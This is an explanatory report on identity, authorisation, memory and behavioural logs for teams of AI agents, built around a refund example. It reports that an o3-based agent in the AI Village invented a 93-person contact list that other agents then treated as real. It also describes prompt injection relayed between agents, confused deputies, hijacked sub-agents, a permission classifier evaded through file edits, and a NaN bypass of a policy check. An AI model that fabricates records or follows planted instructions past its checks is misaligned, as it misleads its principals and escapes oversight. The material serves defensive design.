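# Identity, Authorisation, Memory and Behavioural Logs for Teams of AI Agents

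## Teams of AI agents and what is asked of each member

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Two or more agents working on a shared task form a team, and large teams are often called swarms. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents, answer customers and arrange travel. When several agents share a job, the person accountable for the outcome needs to be able to find out which agent acted, on whose authority, using what stored information, and with what result. This information is usually in one place when there is a single agent, but in a team it is spread across several agents, none of which has all of it.

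Those questions lead to four requirements for each member of the team. Each agent needs its own identity, so that people and programs can tell it apart from other agents. It needs bounded authority, meaning a definite limit on what it may do and for whom. It needs managed memory, meaning that the notes and files it keeps or shares should show where each item came from and whether it is still valid. Finally, it needs a behavioural log, a stored record of its inputs, messages, tool calls, decisions and results.

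### What an agent is

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or send money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes two layers of software around the model. The harness turns the model's text into actions and runs the agent's working loop. In this loop, the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes what happened, and repeats these steps until the job is done. The scaffold adds particular tools and services, including any memory that outlasts a single task.

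Suppose an agent has to check whether a customer has been refunded. The model writes a text request to query the order database. The harness runs the query and adds the result, also as text, to the model's next input. The model then generates the next step. Because the model never accesses the database directly, ordinary software can check, refuse or log the request before it runs. Most controls on agents are applied at this stage.

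The model also works only from its context window, the text it is given. Anything it learned last week has to be reloaded from storage, and the model has no internal way to detect that the stored information is out of date.

One agent design can have many running copies. Each copy, called an agent instance, has its own context, and two instances of the same payments agent can do quite different things. Words such as "plan" and "ask" are shorthand in this field. Reid and colleagues use them for output that we would associate with planning or asking if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

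### How teams are arranged

In one arrangement, a single agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and hands parts of it to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for this purpose. In the other arrangement, the agents are peers that message each other directly and take work from a shared list.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes both sub-agents and "agent teams". A sub-agent has its own context window and returns its result to the main agent. Members of a team exchange messages through mailbox files, claim tasks from a shared list, and can read a file that lists every member's name and ID. The two arrangements overlap in practice, because a team still has a lead that creates tasks and some sub-agents can message one another. Anthropic calls the team feature experimental and leaves it off by default.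 Once a user switches it on, the program can start teammates without asking for confirmation, so she may be responsible for a team she did not request.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent influences another as a link, including a shared file. Such indirect links are the most common kind at present. The researchers conclude from conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents, except mainly in coding. Elsewhere, agents that work for different people in the same organisation may affect each other through the documents, calendars and code that those people share.

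### Complaint 417

Ana, a manager, asks a team of agents to resolve complaint 417 about order 9021, a £60 item. Ana is the team's principal, which means that the agents act on her behalf and she answers for them. The orchestrator asks a records agent whether the customer has already had a refund. If not, the orchestrator will ask a payments agent to issue one.

The team's shared notes include one from Monday morning that reads "no refund issued", which was true at the time. On Monday afternoon a human colleague refunded the order but didn't update the note. On Tuesday the records agent finds the note, assumes it is current and reports that no refund has been issued. The orchestrator then instructs the payments agent to issue one, and the customer ends up with £120 for a £60 item, even though nobody attacked the team and no software crashed.

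Language models behave like this in tests. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four models of different sizes a stored fact that had gone out of date and asked them to act. With no other evidence in view, the models followed the outdated value in 92 to 100% of cases. This is less damning than it looks, because the models had nothing else to go on. The records agent was in the same position, with no newer record to compare with the old one. When the researchers supplied a current record in a second set of scenarios, the three larger models almost always ignored an undisguised outdated note, while the smallest followed it in 19% of cases. But when the researchers made the old note look more recent than the current record, the larger models followed it too, and in the strongest version of this test the largest did so every time. All four models were small (0.6 to 8 billion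 parameters), and the "current record" was fixed text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent with a larger model and a live database would behave.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new evidence overturns something an agent has stored. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when a user's question contained one, and they struggled to recognise that one change in a person's circumstances should invalidate related memories. The best model scored 55.2%, according to Hu and Ramachandran.

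A shared record can also be false from the start. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

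### Terms from computer security

Authentication is checking that an agent is the one it claims to be. Authorisation is deciding whether that agent may take a given action. When the payments agent receives an instruction to refund order 9021, authentication establishes that the message really came from the orchestrator, and authorisation establishes that the orchestrator may order this refund. If the instruction came from the records agent and correctly identified its sender, it would pass authentication but fail authorisation, because the records agent is not allowed to order payments. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, treats the two separately. It also covers a problem that is harder for agents than for ordinary software, which is how to grant only the permissions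 a task needs when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will have to take.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard calculation produces from any piece of data. The same data always give the same hash. Changing even one letter gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Someone who kept the hash of Monday's note could therefore tell on Wednesday whether the note had changed. The hash would not show who changed it, because anybody can do the calculation.

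A cryptographic signature fills that gap. The signer holds two matching keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with a hash of the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true, so a correctly signed "no refund issued" would still have misled the records agent.

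An access token is a signed, usually short-lived digital pass that specifies what its holder may do. The payments agent's token might allow one refund of up to £60 on order 9021 before six o'clock on Tuesday. The software that guards the payment system checks the signature, limits and expiry time, and refuses any request that fails a check. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, like a cinema ticket, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. When the orchestrator delegates part of the authority Ana gave it to the payments agent, the new token should allow no more than the orchestrator's own token did.

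Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. For example, a customer could write in a complaint that any agent reading it must also refund a second order. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in multi-agent systems, describes how such text can pass from one agent to another. The records agent that reads the complaint may not be able to make payments, but it can repeat the demand to the payments agent, which can. If the payments agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request that the requester had no right to make.

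### Where the four requirements come from

The starting point is Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Their worry was that an agent can take many consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices, and can start further agents that nobody has a method of detecting. Regulators, companies and users would then lack basic information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, which the paper calls visibility. It proposes three measures:

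- Agent identifiers, attached to an agent's outputs, tell the other side that an agent is involved and, in the stricter versions, which one.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what breaks a rule. It need not store anything, just as a chat service can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation.
- Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can trace the cause of a harm afterwards.

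Permissions and memory have only a small part in this scheme. An identifier may carry an "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's permissions and goals, and a log may note how the agent manages its memory. The paper presents a set of options, reports no experiments, and explicitly does not call for immediate implementation. Its main reservation is privacy. If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a full record of an agent amounts to a record of its user, and a government or company could misuse it for surveillance.

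By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted from informing outsiders to giving whoever runs the team control over it. Reid and colleagues class identity and execution logs as foundational controls, meaning that other safeguards cannot work without them. Attribution, or assigning responsibility for an outcome to particular agents and principals, requires both an ID for each instance and a record of the whole chain of actions. Authorisation requires an identity to attach permissions to, and oversight requires a record that a person can read in time to intervene. The same report lists the other two requirements as preventive measures: each handover of a task should narrow the permissions that go with it, and shared files should carry a record of their provenance (where the information came from, who wrote it and when). NIST's draft covers much the same topics, but as questions for public comment.

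The case for the log also rests on the distinction Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) draw in *Auditable Agents* between accountability and auditability. Accountability means being able to determine whether an agent complied with the rules and who is responsible, and auditability is the system property that makes this possible. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Without auditability, an organisation can name a responsible manager for every agent, as Ana is for hers, and still be unable to tell her what she is responsible for.

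### What each requirement would change for Ana

A separate identity for every instance would show which one wrote the note, which gave the records agent's answer and which made the second payment, and would distinguish the colleague's refund from the agents' own. Bounded authority could have stopped the second payment if the payments agent's token allowed one refund per order and the payment system counted the colleague's refund towards that limit. Managed memory would have put a date and an author on the note and required the records agent to check anything a day old against the payment records before any payment. The log would show on Wednesday that the records agent had read Monday's note and nothing later, so Ana could correct the procedure instead of guessing which agent was at fault.

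Authorisation and memory could have saved the £60, but only with rules that fit this kind of mistake. A token that only capped each refund at £60 would have let the second payment through. Identity and the log would mainly have shortened the inquiry, although a person or program watching the log as it grew might have caught the payment in time.

### What the requirements do not supply

An agent with valid credentials can still make mistakes or coordinate poorly with other agents. A records agent, for example, can misread a database entry. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and others in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. The agents drifted off the task, withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, or acted against their own stated reasoning.

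Permissions don't supply judgement either. A token can establish that the payments agent may refund order 9021, but not whether a refund is the right answer to complaint 417 or whether the customer would rather have a replacement. The same gap remains when an attacker is involved. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells security software for agents, argue in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) that permissions must hold even if an attacker controls everything a model writes. They built a checkpoint between agents and tools and simulated 2,000 delegations in which an attacker controlled one sub-agent. With an unrestricted pass, that sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated system. Behind the checkpoint, it could reach only the actions needed for its own task, 1.5 on average. This is a large reduction, though the company was testing its own design. The attacker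 can still misuse the actions that remain, which would lose money if the sub-agent's task is to pay refunds.

Good aims are harder to verify. Raza and colleagues distinguish trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, whether the system behaves safely and predictably enough to deserve that trust. Ana can use an identity check to confirm which agent she is dealing with, but not whether it is trustworthy. A log helps somewhat more, since a pattern of conduct is evidence about what an agent is doing and why. Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes down before it acts can differ from the strategy it follows, but they still count that reasoning among the best evidence available.

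A team of AI agents can be unsafe even if each member is competent, well behaved and passes its own tests, because some behaviour arises only when agents interact over many rounds. In the hardest cases, the harm results from many actions that were each reasonable on their own, and no single step was decisive. Even with a complete log, an investigator can then trace the harm only to the group as a whole, not to a particular agent.

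## Giving each agent an identity

A digital identity is a name and a way to prove that the name belongs to whoever is using it. Programs have long had such identities in the form of service accounts, which are logins for software instead of people. Service accounts work less well for a team of agents, because many copies of one agent can use the same login at once and behave differently. Whoever builds the team has to decide what each name refers to, which facts go with it, how an agent proves the name is its own, and when the name stops being valid.

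### What the name refers to

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry reports and distinguished several things people call an agent's identity. The model is the trained set of weights, so two deployments of the same weights share one model identity even if they do different work. The agent is a configuration of a model, its instructions and the tools it may use. The workload is a running process on a particular machine, and one configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. They also count delegated authority as identity, though it concerns what an agent may do more than which agent it is.

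An investigator often needs to identify something narrower still, a single instance of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as one context window together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same agent can act differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the processes in an operating system, which are numbered so that an administrator can watch or stop one without affecting the others. The comparison isn't exact, because a provider can run requests from several instances together on one chip. One process can also hold several sessions, and an identity for the process would then cover all of them.

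The definition needs extra rules for sessions that are reloaded or branched. If a user saves a session and reloads it later, *IDs for AI Systems* tentatively suggests keeping the old ID, because the earlier history still helps explain the instance's behaviour. If the user returns to an earlier point and continues in two directions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the common ancestor. The paper treats instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share. Ana's agents share notes, so instance IDs show which instance acted but don't separate the causes of its actions.

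How finely to divide identities depends on what is at stake. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, allows one identity per model, per function or per instance. A fraud-detection model shared by many customers might need only one identity, but the guidance recommends one per instance for sensitive or regulated data. The records agent falls into this second category because the team makes payments based on its answers.

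### Three copies of the records agent

Suppose complaints pile up on Tuesday and Ana's team runs three copies of the records agent. They have the same model, instructions and tools, and run as separate processes on one server. At 10:01 copy 1 opens the refunds table for an unrelated complaint. At 10:02 copy 2 reads Monday's note about order 9021 and reports that no refund has been issued, without opening the refunds table. Copy 3 is summarising old cases.

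If the copies share a service account called "records-service", the database log shows that records-service opened the refunds table at 10:01, and the message log shows that records-service answered complaint 417 a minute later. Ana would reasonably conclude that the agent looked at the refunds and misread them. She might then rewrite its instructions for reading the table, which wouldn't fix the problem. The network address wouldn't help her tell the copies apart, because all three run on the same server.

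| Ana's question | One shared account | One identity per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy answered complaint 417? | One of three | records-2 |
| Did that copy open the refunds table? | Unknown, and the log suggests that it did | No, records-1 opened it |
| Which other cases should she recheck? | Everything the three copies handled | The cases records-2 handled |
| Can she stop the faulty copy alone? | No, blocking the account stops all three | Yes |
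| Why did the copy rely on the note? | Unknown | Still unknown without a log of its inputs |

The right-hand column applies only if the database and the message system record each copy's name. If they record only "records agent", having separate identities doesn't help.

Shared credentials are nonetheless common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, much like a password. The figures are a rough guide, because Gravitee is a software vendor with products to sell. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by NIST staff, describes a related habit of people sharing their own logins with agents. The logs then attribute the agent's actions to the person, who has no good way to show otherwise.

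The Coalition for Secure AI gives inconsistent advice on shared accounts. It tells organisations to eliminate them in the first phase of adoption, because they hide whether a person, a system or an agent acted. Yet it also offers a "Crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one service account and carry a group label. That label would let Ana tell her team from another team, but not copy 1 from copy 2, so a team that adopts the pattern also needs an identifier for each member.

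### Facts that go with the name

A name such as records-2 is useful mainly as a way to look up information about the agent. Chan and colleagues describe an ID as an identifier plus attributes, and compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. For an agent in a team, the most useful attributes are its owner, model, instructions and tools, and the agent that started it.

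**The owner.** Agents have no legal standing, so somebody else has to answer for them. Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" to mean verifying who that person or company is and then connecting that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a number plate, which anyone can read although only a registry holds the driver's details. Several parties can share responsibility, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs both. The registry entry for records-2 would name Ana as principal and might also list the engineers who maintain the software, so that a colleague who sees the agent misbehaving knows whom to call.

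**The model and code.** If an attacker replaces the approved model file but leaves the agent's credentials untouched, the agent keeps running under its old name with a different model. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a signed manifest, a file that lists the model's hash, its version and who approved it. When the agent starts, a separate program compares the loaded model with the manifest. If they differ, the program blocks the agent from high-impact actions and triggers revocation. This works best when an organisation runs the model itself. A company that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the weights and has to rely on the provider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes model developers responsible for announcing material changes, such as fine-tuning, so that deployers know when to repeat the check.

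**The instructions and tools.** A registry can store a hash of the agent's standing instructions. Anyone can then detect a change without reading the instructions, which helps when they contain private information. The hash doesn't cover what the agent reads while it works. Some systems also publish an Agent Card, a file in which the operator lists the agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nobody else has confirmed its contents.

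The entry for records-2 should name its parent, the orchestrator that started it. Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of such links with a user whose agent creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. Each call record holds a sub-agent's ID, which leads back through the parent to the user. A user can easily avoid these links by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand. They note that to catch this, a provider would have to compare the contents of the user's sessions, which is intrusive and perhaps justified only when the stakes are high.

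### How an agent proves its identity

Chan and colleagues list three ways to cheat an ID system. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the recipient, create a false ID in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration in transit, and a signature from the issuer exposes forgeries. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is harder to prevent, because software can be copied along with any secret stored inside it.

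NIST explains that a static API key does not prove the identity of whoever uses it, because any person or program that obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A better system checks the running software before issuing it a short-lived credential.

The first step is to register the agent. Registration helps accountability only if a known person or a controlled deployment system carries it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, criticises a registration method that early versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, relied on. The method let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials, which produced large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or company.

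SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, shows how the rest can work. It is an open standard for identifying running software and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, it predates AI agents. SPIRE is the reference program that implements it. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) and Otsuka and colleagues describe the procedure, which for the records agent would run as follows:

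1. An administrator registers a name, such as "agents/records" within the company's domain, and the conditions a process must meet to receive it. The conditions might be a particular user account on the machine and a particular hash of the packaged software.
2. Every host machine runs a helper program. A central server verifies the identity of the machine before it trusts the helper. SPIRE's term for the helper is "agent", although it involves no AI, and its term for this step is agent attestation.
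3. When the records agent starts, its process asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password, so nobody has to store one.
4. The helper asks the operating system and the container platform, which launches packaged software, about the process and compares the answers with the registered conditions. This is workload attestation.
5. If everything matches, the process receives a short-lived document that contains its name, either a certificate or a signed token. SPIRE replaces the document automatically before it expires.
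6. When the records agent connects to another program with such a certificate, each side checks the other's certificate before they exchange data.

A hostile program on the same machine can send the request in step 3, but it fails the comparison in step 4. The helper has to run on the same machine as the process because it relies on information from the local operating system.

Ana's three copies would still all receive the same name, because they run the same software under the same user account and so meet the same conditions. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample SPIFFE identifier also names a role, "invoice-agent", rather than a running copy. To name the copies records-1, records-2 and records-3, her engineers would have to register a condition that differs between them, or have the software that launches each copy assign it an instance number and attach that number to every action.

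*AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, and that a SPIFFE name used when calling a tool has no counterpart in the protocol agents use to talk to each other. These criticisms call for some caution because the proposal competes with SPIFFE. It also concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for stable services, and lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. A records agent that works through complaints all day resembles those services. For a sub-agent that lasts two seconds, a team may have to settle for an instance number that the sub-agent's longer-lived parent vouches for.

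#### Making a stolen token useless

Proof of possession ties an access token to a private key, so that only someone who holds the key can use the token. In DPoP, one standard for this, the records agent generates a pair of keys, and the server that issues the token records the public key in it. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the receiving system checks both the token and the signature. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which the agent signs the type of request, its address, the time and a number used only once, so that a thief can't replay an old request.

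The signature also helps when a request passes through several programs. A secure connection identifies only the two programs at its ends, so if the orchestrator's message reaches the payment system through a gateway, the payment system's connection identifies the gateway. A signature sent with the message still identifies the orchestrator.

A thief who copies the private key along with the token defeats the scheme. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping a high-risk agent's key in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. The enclave generates the key and signs a statement identifying the code it is running. A separate service checks the statement and issues a credential that is valid only for that key. Otsuka and colleagues add that an operator can set up the same enclave on many machines, so the method makes cloning harder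 but doesn't prove that only one copy exists. It also doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the agent through its inputs, because the genuine agent then signs the attacker's requests with its own key.

### Expiry, revocation and retirement

If a credential expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour. Frequent expiry requires automatic renewal, or rotation, in which the old credential overlaps briefly with the new one so that work isn't interrupted. If Ana starts an agent on a long task in the afternoon, it may still be working after she has logged off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for a clear policy on whether the agent's credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

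Revocation ends a credential early. If Ana learns at 10:30 that records-2 is giving wrong answers, she can withdraw its certificate and leave the other copies running. The systems that accept the certificate must also be told, and many would otherwise keep accepting it until it expired. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol, CAEP, in which the issuer notifies every subscribed system as soon as it withdraws access. Where systems don't subscribe, South suggests limiting the number of uses as well as the time. If records-2 is limited to 50 lookups, then even if the revocation is late, it can make only the lookups it has left.

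South distinguishes revocation from retirement. Revoking an agent's current credentials can leave its registration in place, and an attacker who controls a forgotten registration could use it to obtain new credentials. To retire an agent, the operator removes its registration from every connected system, destroys its private keys and cancels any authority it passed to others. The operator should still keep a record of the name. The Coalition for Secure AI has the registry mark the identity as retired and preserves the logs, subject to the organisation's rules on keeping data. Without that record, Ana could find "records-2" in Tuesday's logs on Wednesday and be unable to find out what it was. Reusing the name for a new copy would be worse, because the two histories would merge.

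Changing an agent's model or instructions is a case between renewing its identity and retiring it. Chan and colleagues would give a fine-tuned system a new identifier that links to the old one. The link keeps the system's history available, and the new identifier is a warning that earlier test results may no longer apply.

### IDs for outsiders

The identities described so far serve the company that runs the team. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes IDs that would also let people and businesses find out about an unfamiliar agent they encounter. The agent would send its ID with each request. One part of the ID would be the same for every instance of a system, and another part would be unique to each instance. The ID would link to a description of the system, a database of past incidents and the IDs of parent and child instances.

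In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a shopping agent malfunctions and floods online forums with messages. Each forum can already cancel the agent's key, but the agent can move on to the next forum. If the forums could see a common ID, they would all report it to the company that runs the agent, which could then shut the agent down. In the case of the scam calls, the paper concedes that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so IDs might only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* explains that existing credentials aren't enough here, because an access token for one service doesn't link the agent's activity there to what it does elsewhere, or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

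Both papers discuss objections at length. One is that an attacker's agent could use a stolen ID to send spam or attack a computer system, and the innocent owner might lack the expertise to prove what happened. Chan and colleagues reply that everyone who can see an ID should learn when it has been compromised, and that investigators should never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Owners might also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to be reluctant, because a borrower could damage the ID's reputation, but they admit that it would be hard to stop one agent from buying goods for another.

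An ID also makes a particular agent easier to target. If records of its activity leak, attackers can pick out agents that handle money, see which websites they visit and plant prompt injections there. Advertisers and political campaigns could likewise try to influence people through their assistants. Chan and colleagues list this problem as an open research question.

An agent's ID can threaten its user's privacy even if the ID itself doesn't reveal who she is. The times and details of the agent's activity can give her away, and a government could force a company to disclose who is behind an ID. The papers propose showing each party only the attributes it needs, or leaving the owner's identity with a trusted intermediary. Cryptographic methods can go further and prove a single fact, such as permission to read a medical file, while hiding everything else. Otsuka and colleagues observe that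 even these methods leave a record of when an agent sought verification and from whom. Across a whole organisation, these records together show what its agents do.

Large companies have staff to manage certificates, but hobbyists and small firms may not, and services may shut out their agents. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically, as a model for lowering this barrier. The same problem exists inside organisations. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when strict rules block useful but unregistered agents, employees move those agents to channels that nobody logs, which reduces the oversight the rules were meant to provide.

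These objections are strongest for IDs used on the open internet. Ana's company can keep its agents' names inside its own systems, where outsiders can't collect them, so its main remaining concerns are theft by insiders and the cost of administration. Even for public use, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. It suggests that services slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

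### What a valid identity leaves open

If records-2 presents a current certificate, a matching key and an approved model, the payment system can be confident about which software is connecting, but not about whether it does its job well. A third party could test the agent and attach a certificate of the result, but that certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

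The certificate also doesn't show that the agent is free of outside control. A customer's complaint can contain a prompt injection that takes over records-2 halfway through its work. The software, key and model hash stay the same, so every identity check still passes. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate "the container and not the content".

An agent's past conduct is also a weaker guide to its future behaviour than a person's would be. A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and a new model version or a revised prompt can change its behaviour much more. A good record under the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if the name stays the same. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) tries to address this by adding a second check at each interaction, to test whether the agent's context and capabilities are still valid. Xu's experiments measured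 how many agents the system could handle at once. The check needs that capacity to be practical, but the results don't show how often it would catch a hijacked agent.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states that no deterministic method can yet pick out one agent among thousands that are structurally identical. Its proposed framework includes fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour. But identical copies have the same algorithm, and the variability that Otsuka and colleagues describe makes behaviour an unreliable mark of identity. For now, copies can be told apart mainly by the separate name and key that the launching system gives each one. This is adequate when one company controls that system, but much less so when the agent belongs to a stranger.

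Standards are incomplete too. An early-2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, combines SPIFFE with OAuth, the usual web standard for granting programs access. Otsuka and colleagues report that in April the draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security". *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the method for using a SPIFFE identity to log in to an OAuth server was also still a draft in November 2026. SPIFFE's own checks are established and in production use, but a company that wants to connect them to its permission system has to build on drafts that may change or write the connection itself.

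## Setting and passing on what an agent may do

Least privilege is the principle, decades older than AI agents, that a person or program should hold only the permissions its current task requires. While the team works on complaint 417, the payments agent should be able to refund order 9021 and do nothing else. To apply this principle, a team needs software that checks each action before it happens. It also needs a way for an agent that delegates part of its task to pass on only the permissions that part requires.

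### Checking a single action

An agent reads or changes things outside the model only through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) therefore treats each tool call as the moment to decide whether the agent may act. A broad permission granted when the agent starts doesn't show whether a particular call, with the values it contains, belongs to the task.

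South describes a common way to build the check. A gateway between the agents and their tools, called the policy enforcement point, intercepts each call. It passes the details to a separate service, the policy decision point, which applies the organisation's rules and allows or refuses the call. For the refund in complaint 417, the details would be:

- the agent: the payments agent, whose identity the gateway has already verified
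- the action: a refund of £60
- the resource: order 9021
- the task: complaint 417, on behalf of Ana
- current conditions: it is 10:06 on Tuesday, and the agent has made no refund under this permission so far

If the service allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment system. Otherwise, the gateway blocks it and the agent receives an error. The rules are ordinary code, so the same details always produce the same decision. The gateway only controls calls that pass through it, so the company must also block any other route to the payment system, such as a direct network connection from the agent.

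Many agents run without such a check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values the model has chosen. An agent with a refund tool can request a refund on someone else's order as long as the values are in the right format. Dantuluri and Sundi reached the same conclusion about three toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, though they tested only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of these toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so whoever builds the team has to add the check.

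Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, is a small example of what is missing. It applies four tests to each call:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, appear on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that changes something carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat of the same request.

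ScopeGate refuses a call that fails any test or causes an error. An early version had a bug in the third test, which only checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for the result of an invalid calculation, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A payment of "not a number" therefore passed the test.

After the fix, ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls designed to get past it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten is too few to show how often it would block legitimate work in practice. The payments in the test were simulated.

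### Why instructions to the model cannot replace the check

A developer could instead write "never refund more than £60" in the agent's instructions. Plain language is easy to write and can express limits that are awkward to turn into rules. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that plain language isn't reliable enough to be the only control. The meaning of "sensitive data", for example, depends on context, and a model may resolve conflicting instructions in a way nobody intended.

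Prompt injection is a more serious problem, because the attacker's text reaches the same model that is supposed to enforce the limit. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in material that two small open models read while doing office tasks. One model requested the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials and the other in 44. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship model never attempted it. Even a low failure rate is too high for a limit on payments, because a customer can submit as many complaints as he likes.

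A classifier that screens an agent's actions can also miss some of them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

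A check outside the model limits what an attacker gains from prompt injection, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. Suppose the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund order 9022 as well, and the payments agent's model follows it. The agent requests the refund, but the gateway blocks it because the permission covers only order 9021 and the attacker's text can't change that permission. The agent might still waste time, write a false report or misuse the permission it does have.

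This protection depends on where the rules come from. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate a user's plain-language limits into formal rules, which the user then reviews and approves. Mellafe Zuvic rejects this and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even in a draft written ahead of time, because whatever misleads the model could then also loosen the rule. The risk seems smaller if the drafting model reads only Ana's instructions, not the complaint. Ana could still approve a rule broader than she meant, particularly if it is long.

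South and colleagues also recommend that most rules refer to resources, such as files and databases, rather than tasks. A company can list its databases, and ordinary software can mark one as read-only. A task such as "resolve the complaint fairly" is much harder to express as a set of permitted operations.

### Passing authority to another agent

The simplest way for the orchestrator to involve the payments agent is to share its own access token. The payments agent then has all of the orchestrator's authority, including permissions it doesn't need. With this arrangement, one hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, as described earlier.

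The OAuth standard has an extension called token exchange that avoids this. Following South's description, it would work like this for complaint 417:

1. Ana logs in and approves the task. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the orchestrator a token for it.
2. The orchestrator sends this token to the server and requests a narrower one for the payments agent.
3. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token. One field names Ana as the source of the authority, and another names the payments agent as the party that is acting.
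4. The payments agent presents the new token with its refund request, and the gateway can read and log both names.

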